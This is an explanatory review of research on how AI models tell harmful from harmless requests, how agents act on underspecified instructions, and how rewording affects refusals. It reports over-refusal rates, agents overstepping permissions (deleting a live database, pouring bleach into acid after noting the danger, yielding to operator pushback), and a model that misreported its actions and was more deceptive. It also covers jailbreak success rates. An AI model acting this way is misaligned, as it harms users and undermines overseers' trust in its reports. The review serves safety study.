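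Here is an invented test with 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | TPR | FPR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 180 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |
| B | 90 | about 310 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.28 + 0.40 = 1.68 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 |

Models B and C both have an attack success rate of 10%, so they score the same on a test with only harmful requests. But Model C is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Model B is no better at this than Model A, and it refuses more of the harmful requests only because it refuses more often in general.

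More caution can still be the right choice. Compared with model A, model B gives 10 fewer harmful answers and refuses 130 more harmless requests. Model B is the better choice if a harmful answer is more than 13 times as bad as a needless refusal, which is plausible for biological weapons but not for rude jokes.

The same calculation helps with some earlier results. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training on a checklist of harms cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 7% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.0% to 9.4%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.35 before the training and 2.79 after it. If the original models had only become cautious enough to refuse 9.4% of harmless requests, PAIR would still have succeeded about 49% of the time. The checklist therefore seems to have improved the models' judgement as well as making them more cautious. (This is a rough estimate,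 because it uses averages over four models and only the harmful requests were under attack.)

Real scores may not follow bell curves. Researchers can avoid assuming that they do by testing each method at several levels of caution and plotting the share of harmful requests it refuses against the share of harmless requests it refuses. If one method's curve is better than another's throughout, that method is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, whatever the shape of its scores.

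### Rewarding answers to requests that only sound harmful

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison. Their method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about each request. They first lightly fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for 1,000 harmful requests. The traces didn't have to be perfectly safe, because their purpose was to get the model to reason in varied ways, so that there would be different attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

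The reinforcement learning used 2,000 prompts, a mixture of harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests and what the researchers call ambiguous prompts. The ambiguous prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. They are ambiguous only on the surface, since the reward always treats them as harmless. The reward was

- for harmful prompts: f · s, where s = 1 if m < 0.1, and otherwise s = 1 − m
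- for harmless and ambiguous prompts: f · σ(g)

Here f is 1 if the model formats its reasoning properly and 0 if it doesn't. A moderation tool scores the answer for several kinds of harm, and m is the highest of those scores. A separate reward model scores how well the answer does the task, and σ converts that score, g, to a number between 0 and 1.

A refusal can earn the maximum reward on a harmful request but should score poorly on a harmless one. The prompt doesn't specify which reward applies, so the model has to judge whether the request is harmful to do well on both. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too.

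To trace a curve, the researchers varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests, much as moving from model A to model B did. They did the same for three other methods: supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning without reasoning. All used the same prompts and a matched amount of computation.

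At a similar level of resistance to four kinds of jailbreak, TARS refused the fewest harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, which was not used in training. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also did better than fine-tuning with reasoning, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the result. Including the OR-Bench prompts in training reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

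This is good evidence that the model's judgement improved, but weaker evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar requests. OR-Bench and XSTest differ in wording and source, but both consist of harmless requests that sound harmful, so the model was tested on much the same kind of request it had been trained on.

The trained model also reasoned for longer on less clear-cut subjects. Its reasoning averaged 290 tokens for requests for hate speech, 306 for help with crimes, 372 for potentially inappropriate topics and 457 for advice that calls for a qualified professional. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the model adjusting its reasoning to the difficulty of the request. But the answers also grew from 165 to 609 tokens across the same four groups, so some subjects may just need more words. The experiment didn't test whether longer reasoning about a given request led to a better decision.

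Against PAIR, TARS almost always finished its reasoning, and when it did, it resisted 94% of attacks. The model trained only to imitate reasoning resisted 73%. An attack that uses TARS's parameters to target its reasoning kept it from finishing that reasoning about 31% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also report that their small model balances safety and refusals better than models with 8 billion parameters, including some with a specialised defence against jailbreaks. This comparison is less convincing because a very small model may not know enough to give useful instructions for a crime, and a safety test could count that as resistance. The main comparison avoids this problem because every method in it started with the same small model.

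### Training classifiers to state the user's purpose

TARS leaves the model to work out what matters in a request. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) instead trained guard models to state what the user wants before labelling the request as harmful or safe. They chose difficult requests, which an ensemble of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. Six students then wrote a sentence about what each user was trying to obtain and judged whether the request was harmful, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests.

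People also found the requests hard to label. Students who labelled the same request agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their labels differed from the original ones for 27.5% of the requests. Some answers that researchers count as errors on such data will therefore be defensible.

The baseline was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to reproduce the students' descriptions and labels. Two methods trained this baseline further to prefer a student's description to a faulty one it had generated. In one method, the faulty description had led to the wrong label, and in the other, the label was right but the description misrepresented the user's purpose. A third method applied reinforcement learning to the original Llama model. The table shows average F1 scores across five test sets.

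| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.749 |
| Fine-tuning on students' descriptions and labels (baseline) | 0.792 |
| Preference training, descriptions with wrong labels | 0.812 |
| Preference training, unfaithful descriptions with right labels | 0.809 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the label | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the label and a faithful description | 0.836 |

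The last figure is impressive for such a small dataset, since the highest score for an existing guard model was 0.809. The two results for preference training are weaker than they look because each comes from the best of ten runs, chosen on separate validation data. The averages over all ten runs were 0.795 and 0.786, about the same as the baseline.

The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because both models had to describe the user's purpose and only the reward differed. Rewarding faithful descriptions helped most on XSTest, where F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958, and on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, where it rose from 0.685 to 0.743. Scores on two of the other three sets fell slightly.

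F1 doesn't show which error changed. If the invented test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, models A and B would both score about 0.80. With more harmful requests than harmless ones, B would score higher just by being more cautious. The large gain on XSTest makes greater caution a less likely explanation here, because that set was designed to expose over-refusal, but Ferrao and colleagues don't report the two error rates needed to confirm this.

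They also looked at 518 requests that the baseline had mislabelled. At least one of the three later methods (counting reinforcement learning only with the full reward) labelled 66% to 73% of these correctly, depending on the test set. No single model corrected that many, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which of the three to trust. If three classifiers guessed at random, at least one would be right on 87.5% of the errors (1 − 0.5³), but each would also mislabel half the requests that the baseline had labelled correctly. The F1 scores are a better guide to the overall benefit.

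On the two test sets with many manipulated prompts, about two-thirds of the baseline's errors were harmful requests that it labelled safe. When it described the user's purpose, it often repeated the user's cover story. For one request about an invented substance resembling a known poison, the baseline described only a hypothetical substance, while a model with preference training identified the resemblance and labelled the request harmful.

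On ToxicChat, slightly more than half the errors were false alarms. For example, one user asked whether the model was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. The baseline and the model trained with reinforcement learning described this question in almost the same words, but only the baseline labeled it harmful. The baseline had interpreted the request correctly but still flagged it because of its topic. Preference training tended to help more with harmful requests disguised by cover stories, while reinforcement learning tended to help more with false alarms.

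None of the three methods corrected the remaining 27% to 34%. In one example, a self-described civil engineer asks for a safe and controlled way to destroy a massive old structure. The students labeled this request harmful, but every model classified it as a safe request for a demolition guide, which is a reasonable reading. Better training may not help with such cases, because the prompts don't contain the information needed to classify them.

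### When only a few false alarms are acceptable

Ferrao and colleagues' best model reasons before it gives a label, and its average score supports this approach. But a company that screens millions of mostly harmless messages needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, even model C would refuse about 100 harmless messages for every harmful one it caught.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps under this constraint. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe, and compared its performance with and without reasoning before the label. They flagged a text when the probability the model gave to "unsafe" passed a threshold, which they set so that at most 1% of safe texts were flagged.

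Reasoning improved average accuracy, but with false alarms limited to 1%, it reduced the share of unsafe texts the model caught from 40.0% to 13.8%. On the invented test, that limit would allow nine false alarms, and the model would catch 40 of the 100 harmful requests without reasoning but only 14 with it.

The result also shows how d′ can mislead. At its ordinary threshold, the reasoning model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and raised false alarms on 15.3% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.76. With neat bell curves, the model should then have caught about 29% under the 1% limit, twice as many as it did. (These are averages over several test sets, so the calculation is approximate.)

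The cause seems to be overconfidence. After reasoning, the model gave most texts a probability of harm close to 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. Chegini and colleagues followed one harmless text through the reasoning of an untuned Llama model, and the probability of harm rose from 9% to 99%. A stricter threshold can't separate false alarms from correct detections when both score close to 1. Without reasoning, the model's mistakes more often had middling scores, so raising the threshold eliminated more of them.

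Telling a model to answer "unsafe" only when it was at least 90% certain helped somewhat. On ToxicChat, the share that the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught under the 1% limit rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, although classification without reasoning still did better overall. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked well on a related task, checking whether an answer agrees with its source. On one set of COVID-19 questions, averaging caught 79.2% of bad answers, compared with 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning. Reasoning therefore doesn't always hurt when the limit is strict, and combining the two modes may be safer than choosing one.

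These experiments test classifiers, which produce a score that a developer can compare with any threshold, whereas a chat model either answers or refuses. The results are compatible with the gains from TARS, but they mean that a reasoning guard model's higher average score is a poor guide to how it will perform where false alarms have to be very rare.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

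If two people send identical messages for different purposes, no model can tell from the message alone which one to refuse and which one to help, so d′ is zero for that pair of requests. A model can still give an answer that would be useful to one person without helping the other much.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle ambiguous requests with a method it calls safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same electrical specifications for setting off a fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained on when to refuse, answered the more technical version in full and refused the blunter one. GPT-5 responded to the technical version by withholding the specifications, referring the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offering to draft a checklist of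 questions for a supplier.

Safe completion starts with the same kind of fine-tuning as deliberative alignment, but the model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is

r = h · s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Safety falls with the severity of any violation. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from offering something else that serves the user's wider goals.

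In an invented example, a detailed answer to a risky request gets h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation gets h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the training favours the general explanation. The model doesn't need to decide whether the user is honest, as long as it can identify which details would be dangerous.

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with safe completion and the other with refusal training. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data. OpenAI tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, which another model sorted into benign, malicious and dual-use (apparently legitimate but open to misuse).

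Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activities. Among answers that the grader considered safe, helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point out of four on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts isn't evidence of better judgement, because a model can gain two points without changing which requests it refuses. A bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, and a refusal with useful alternatives can score 3.

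The gain on dual-use prompts also needs some care to interpret. A licensed fireworks technician would get less from GPT-5's general reply than from o3's full one. The helpfulness score doesn't count this loss because it excludes answers that the grader labelled unsafe.

Human ratings are useful here because they cover all the answers. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules compared the two versions' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activities. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30%. Moving the threshold for refusal would not have improved both safety and helpfulness. However, the reviewers hadn't sent the prompts themselves, so they may have underestimated the value of a missing detail to someone who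 needed it.

When models trained with safe completion gave unsafe answers, those answers were also usually less harmful. In a comparison of OpenAI's commercial models on requests related to biological threats, graders considered 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the training method.

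*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for making refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses. This could make the model more pleasant to use, but it would still refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones as often as before.

### What recent system cards measure

System cards often report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. Anthropic's February 2026 card, for example, includes tests with requests that break the company's rules, harmless requests, harder versions of both, and ambiguous contexts.

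OpenAI's headline measure gives less information about ambiguous requests because, like attack success rate, it doesn't count needless refusals. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used difficult examples based on real conversations and measured how often the model avoided output that OpenAI's rules forbid. Wrong labels can also distort scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, but OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

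Some changes between Claude models seem to be in how readily they refuse requests, rather than in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the test, and refused malicious ones least often. Without the exact rates, we can't rule out some change in judgement in either case.

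Anthropic also places classifiers with their own thresholds around its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable because of its stronger hacking abilities, so it expected the classifiers to block some harmless uses. This is a deliberate choice of caution, like the move from model A to model B.

The classifiers in Fable 5.2 may be better than those in Fable 5.1 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with the newer version in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, a higher blocking threshold can't be the only cause of the drop, because that would have let more harmful requests through. But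 a count of all blocks doesn't show how many were mistakes, and the article gives no figure for robustness.

The table compares these changes with the results of the training experiments.

| Comparison | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARS and other training on the same prompts | Similar or better resistance | Fewer refusals | Better judgement |
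| Reward for faithful descriptions and reward for labels alone | Higher average F1 | Large gain on XSTest | Probably better judgement |
| Safe completion and refusal training | Safer on dual-use prompts | Slightly more helpful | Better judgement about content, and more useful refusals |
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, cybersecurity | More refusals | More refusals | Mainly a moved threshold |
| Opus 5.5 and other Claude models, cybersecurity | Fewest refusals | Most help | Mainly a moved threshold |
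| Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 | Equally robust, according to Anthropic | Probably fewer blocks | Better judgement, if Anthropic is right |

A developer can also change the refusal threshold for only some users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model may be no better at interpreting a request, but the flag adds information that the request doesn't contain. An accurate flag lets the system distinguish between identical messages from an instructor and a criminal, but an instructor who is wrongly flagged will get more refusals than before and may not know why.

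## Acting on instructions that leave out safety information

A user can mean no harm and still give an instruction that leads to harm. Someone who tells an AI agent to "clean up the old files" on a shared drive wants a tidier drive. Their intent is clear, unlike in the example of the hacking instructor and the criminal. But they haven't specified the limits of the task (which files count as old), a possible hazard (whether a colleague still needs them) or the extent of the agent's authority (whether it may delete the files or only archive them).

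The agent has four main options, and each can be a mistake:

| Response | Example | Cost if it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Delete everything older than a year | A colleague loses the only copy of a contract |
| Ask | "May I delete the 2023 folder?" | The user has to answer a needless question |
| Check | See who last opened each file and whether a backup exists | The agent wastes time, or opens files it had no business reading |
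| Decline | Leave the drive alone | The user has to do the work |

Suppose p is the probability that acting will cause a loss L, and a question that would prevent the loss costs c. Asking is worthwhile when

p · L > c

If a question takes the user one minute to answer and a wrong deletion destroys a day's work (480 minutes), the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 1 in 480, or about 0.2%. If the user could restore the files in two minutes, the agent should ask only when the risk is above 50%. The agent should therefore ask more readily when more is at stake, even if it is equally sure of what the user meant. But people stop reading the questions if there are too many. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests.

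### Noticing that information is missing

A model has to notice that a fact is missing before it can ask for it. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested this with development boards, the small circuit boards people use to build electronic devices. Safe limits vary by board. For example, a 9-volt supply suits the Arduino Due but exceeds the 5.5-volt limit of the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010.

The researchers collected 490 safety rules from manufacturers' documents and built 298 scenarios from them, each with a board and a proposed operation. The model had to answer "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient-info". In 41 underspecified scenarios, they left out the quantity that determines whether the operation is safe, so the description fitted both a safe and an unsafe operation.

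They tested six open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the share of correct answers when the prompt included the board's rules and the model had to reason in four steps.

| Model | Clear violations | Well within limits | Underspecified | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 80.5% | 20.7% | 0% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.0% | 86.2% | 19.5% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.1% | 25.9% | 0% | 49.3% |
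| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7% | 55.2% | 4.9% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.8% | 51.7% | 2.4% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.4% | 91.4% | 14.6% | 65.8% |

The models answered "insufficient-info" in only 0.3% to 4.0% of all scenarios, although it was the right answer in 13.8%. This failure is hard to see in overall accuracy, because a model that never gave that answer could still score 86.2% by getting everything else right.

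A high score on clear violations also doesn't mean that a model can tell safe operations from unsafe ones. Llama-3.2-3B scored highest on clear violations, but it was right about only a quarter of the operations well within the limits, so it seems to call most operations unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 48.3% overall, which is higher than Gemma-3-1B's score.

Giving the models the rules and making them reason in steps improved their judgement but also made them more cautious. On average, they accepted 66.3% of unsafe operations without this help and 24.7% with it, while the share of safe operations they called unsafe rose from 35.4% to 48.2%. Their d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless cases, rose from about zero to about 0.7. They still rarely recognised missing information.

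Larger models may do much better. The larger model in each family recognised more of the underspecified cases, and when Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to check their labels, it agreed with them on 209 of 220 scenarios. They don't report how many of the 11 disagreements concerned missing information.

### From chat to robot control

A model that judges a hazard correctly may still act unsafely. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models on the same hazards in conversation and in control of a robot. In each of eleven laboratory and household tasks, the instruction sounded harmless, but following it would cause harm. In one task, the operator asks the robot to put everything that needs cooling in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for chemical reagents.

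The instruction left out the hazard, but the model could always find it, unlike the missing values in BoardSafety. The information was in laboratory records, on a label, in the scene or in what the robot had just done. The only safe response was to decline and tell a person. If the model declined, the operator pushed back up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard.

Six models did each task ten times in each of six settings. The table shows how often they chose or carried out the harmful action, including after pushback.

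| Setting | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Chat about what a robot should do | 14% |
| Chat in which the model is the robot | 13% |
| An image in place of the written description | 24% |
| A complete plan written as robot commands | 32% |
| Step-by-step control, with the scene described in text | 38% |
| Step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm | 47% |

The averages combine very different results for individual models. The unsafe rate rose between the first setting and the last for all three models with freely downloadable parameters, from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3 and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend.

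Good judgement in chat therefore carried over to action in the GPT models but not in DeepSeek or Kimi. Testing only in chat would have made DeepSeek look as safe as the GPT models.

The scoring method also changed between settings, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. A language model judged the answers in the first four settings, while the simulator recorded what happened in the last. Alt checked 50 of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with two, both times because the judge had marked an answer unsafe that he considered safe. Such errors would make the rates of unsafe answers in chat look too high and the gap too small.

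In 73% of unsafe episodes, the models flagged the hazard before acting but went ahead anyway. In one, DeepSeek noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its report, then poured it anyway. The reasoning models that recognised a harmful request and helped anyway behaved similarly, but here the user had no harmful purpose. In robot control, however, about a third of unsafe episodes contained no mention of the hazard, so poor recognition also contributed.

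In 41% of the unsafe episodes, the model carried out the harmful instruction only after the operator pushed back. When controlling the robot, Claude carried out the instruction at once in only 2 of 220 episodes but gave way to the operator in another 54. Most models that gave way did so after the operator's first reassurance, which offered no evidence that the operator understood the danger. The GPT models never gave way.

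The GPT models were also the most cautious when caution wasn't needed. In robot control, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of the harmless task versions unfinished and GPT-6 Astra 28%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models. In some of these cases, the model reasonably asked where to pour waste, and others followed simulator faults. But when Alt added a safe way to do the original tasks, the GPT models completed 16% safely and declined or asked a question in 84%. Claude completed 53% safely and acted unsafely in 3%.

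Alt suggests that developers' safety training covers conversations far better than robot control. This would fit Anthropic's finding that adding unused tools to its safety tasks improved Claude's conduct as an agent. But Alt had no access to the models' training, and the models differ in many other ways. He also tested them on only eleven tasks, all in simulation, so the results are better evidence of a general gap than of any one model's exact failure rate.

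### Limits that the user didn't state

Software agents face the same problem. In 2026, an agent was reportedly working on a test environment for the company PocketOS when it deleted the company's live database and backups. The instruction did not limit the agent to the test environment.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 tasks based on such incidents and on documented software behaviour. Each instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without asking for approval.

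When the instruction named the target exactly, agents were fully correct in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", they were fully correct in only 8.6% of such runs, and in 75.1% they changed something they shouldn't have. The agents usually picked a plausible target and went ahead.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Under the rule p · L > c, the larger potential loss should have made them much more careful. They did ask more often when the target was unclear, perhaps because "Which branch do you mean?" is an easy question to think of, whereas a large potential loss doesn't indicate which fact is missing.

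In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 48 tasks, five models and four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). They removed different kinds of information from the instructions but still judged the results by the original requirements.

| Information removed | Task completed | Limits respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
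| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

The agents usually got stuck when their instructions left out the goal. When the instructions left out the limits instead, the agents finished as often as before but almost always broke those limits. The 4.7% figure makes their judgement look worse than it was, because the test enforced rules they hadn't been told and may have had no way to guess. They could still have asked what they were allowed to do.

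Agents seldom asked questions when the instruction left out safety limits. To estimate the value of asking, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same agent's success rate on the complete instruction. This raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the limits were missing. Since no run had succeeded without the limits, the smaller gain implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of those runs (3.2 divided by the 76.5% success rate on complete instructions). An agent that asks questions when it is stuck may therefore still go ahead without asking when it is unsafe to continue.

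In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents did things the user had not permitted in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning made no significant difference, and the configurations that completed more tasks were neither better nor worse at respecting the limits. *OverAct* (2026) measured a milder problem, how often agents access more information than a request strictly requires. This increased sharply as requests became less specific. Having the agent review its choices and remove unnecessary access reduced this more than having it justify them.

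### Training agents to ask

None of these experiments isolates the effect of broad safety training, because they compare finished models. A model may ask questions often because of its safety training, its other training or its harness. Ji and colleagues found, for example, that the same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% of runs in another. OpenAI's trait experiment doesn't show how safety training affects asking either, because it hardly tested whether the model asked when it needed to.

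*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) comes closest to comparing models with and without safety training. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks with simulated tools. Many of the tasks are legitimate requests with missing details. Language models scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Plaut started with four open models that their developers had already given safety training. The models scored poorly on safety and tended to act at the first opportunity. In one task, the user said that a patient needed more of the diabetes drug metformin but didn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the patient's records.

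He then trained the models on half the tasks to prefer safer runs to riskier ones, and tested them on the other half. Safety scores rose considerably, and Qwen now asked for the new dose. When he later trained the models for helpfulness, they kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness.

But safer models were consistently less helpful (R² = 0.77), even when Plaut trained for safety and helpfulness together. An agent can get full marks for both by looking up the missing details and then acting safely, so this trade-off was not inevitable. The safety score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking good questions, because an agent that refuses everything also usually gets 3 for safety.

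The training was also specific to this kind of task, so the result is not evidence for broad safety training. The original models' poor scores suggest that ordinary safety training had not carried over well to these tasks. Without a comparison to versions that never had ordinary safety training, we can't tell whether it had helped a little or not at all.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, trained a model to ask specifically about hazards. In their main example, a user shows the model a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and tells it to follow the instructions on the labels. Using either product alone is fine, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. The model should ask whether the user plans to mix them, and the training included both answers from users so that the model would learn to respond differently to each.

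Their method, SAFE-PRO, decides when to ask by calculating

u = 0.5 · uncertainty + 0.5 · risk

at each step of the model's reasoning, with both quantities between 0 and 1. The model asks when u reaches 0.65. Triggering questions by uncertainty alone produced about two questions per conversation, yet 30.8% of conversations with users who planned something dangerous still ended in unsafe help. The combined score needed only 0.62 questions and reduced unsafe help to 15.8%. It has a weakness, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge. If the model is completely confident in a dangerous assumption, u can't exceed 0.5, so it will never ask.

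SRPO, an earlier method that trains models to reason safely but not to ask questions, gave unsafe help in 41.2% of these conversations. It also refused 38.4% of harmless requests on a separate test, compared with 19.7% for SAFE-PRO and 24.6% for the original model. SAFE-PRO made fewer of both errors than SRPO, which suggests better judgement rather than general caution. However, SRPO was not trained on the new conversations. A fairer comparison is with a version of SAFE-PRO that couldn't ask questions, which gave unsafe help 38.5% of the time. Even then, the test favours asking, because the simulated users openly stated their dangerous plans, but only when asked.

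Other researchers train models to ask so that they complete tasks correctly, without any focus on safety. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models ask about everything or ask questions too vague to help. They therefore used reinforcement learning with a reward based on how much the user's reply helps to predict the correct answer:

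gain = log p(answer | request, reply) − log p(answer | request)

The model gets almost no reward for a question that draws out a useless reply. A separate reward teaches it when to ask and when to answer directly. A model trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in 83.95% of all cases, vague or complete.

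The AM-Bench results show that a model can ask for details of a task without asking about its hazards. Models can also ask unnecessary questions. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 did so in 38% of the runs in which it asked any questions, while Gemini models more often asked too little.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also want agents to keep going when a task becomes difficult, which can make the agents less likely to stop and ask. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also sometimes misreported what it had done, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag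 Safety Concerns* reports that it was more deceptive than the earlier model.

At the same time, GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to giving up on difficult tasks, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This resembles the trade-off in Plaut's experiment. But the news reports give no failure rates and don't describe the changes in training, so they can't show that greater persistence caused the problem. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

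A model that is cautious with a robot arm won't necessarily respect its limits in other kinds of work. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was one of the two most cautious models in Alt's robot tests. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulation.

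## Asking for the same thing in different words

A test can also keep the purpose of a request fixed, change only the wording, and check whether the model's decision changes. A model that has learned what makes a request harmful should refuse it whether it is written in English, in Chinese or as a clumsy paraphrase, and will be more consistent than one that has learned to react to certain phrases. The test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would be consistent too.

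### One request in five versions

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 370 harmful requests from two public collections. Each request had five versions: the original English, a paraphrase made by machine translation into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases mixed in, and an indirect or hypothetical version. The table shows how often each of the five models tested gave useful harmful content. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

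| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 25.1% |

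No single version was the most dangerous for every model. Only six of the 20 differences from the original wording were statistically significant, and in most of those the new wording made the model safer. The only significant increase in harmful answers was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese.

The last column shows that wording matters, even though the averages suggest it hardly does. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers less than half as often to the mixed-language version as to the original. But different wordings drew harmful answers to different requests, so 27.8% of requests got a harmful answer in at least one version. A test with only the original wording would have missed nearly half of those requests.

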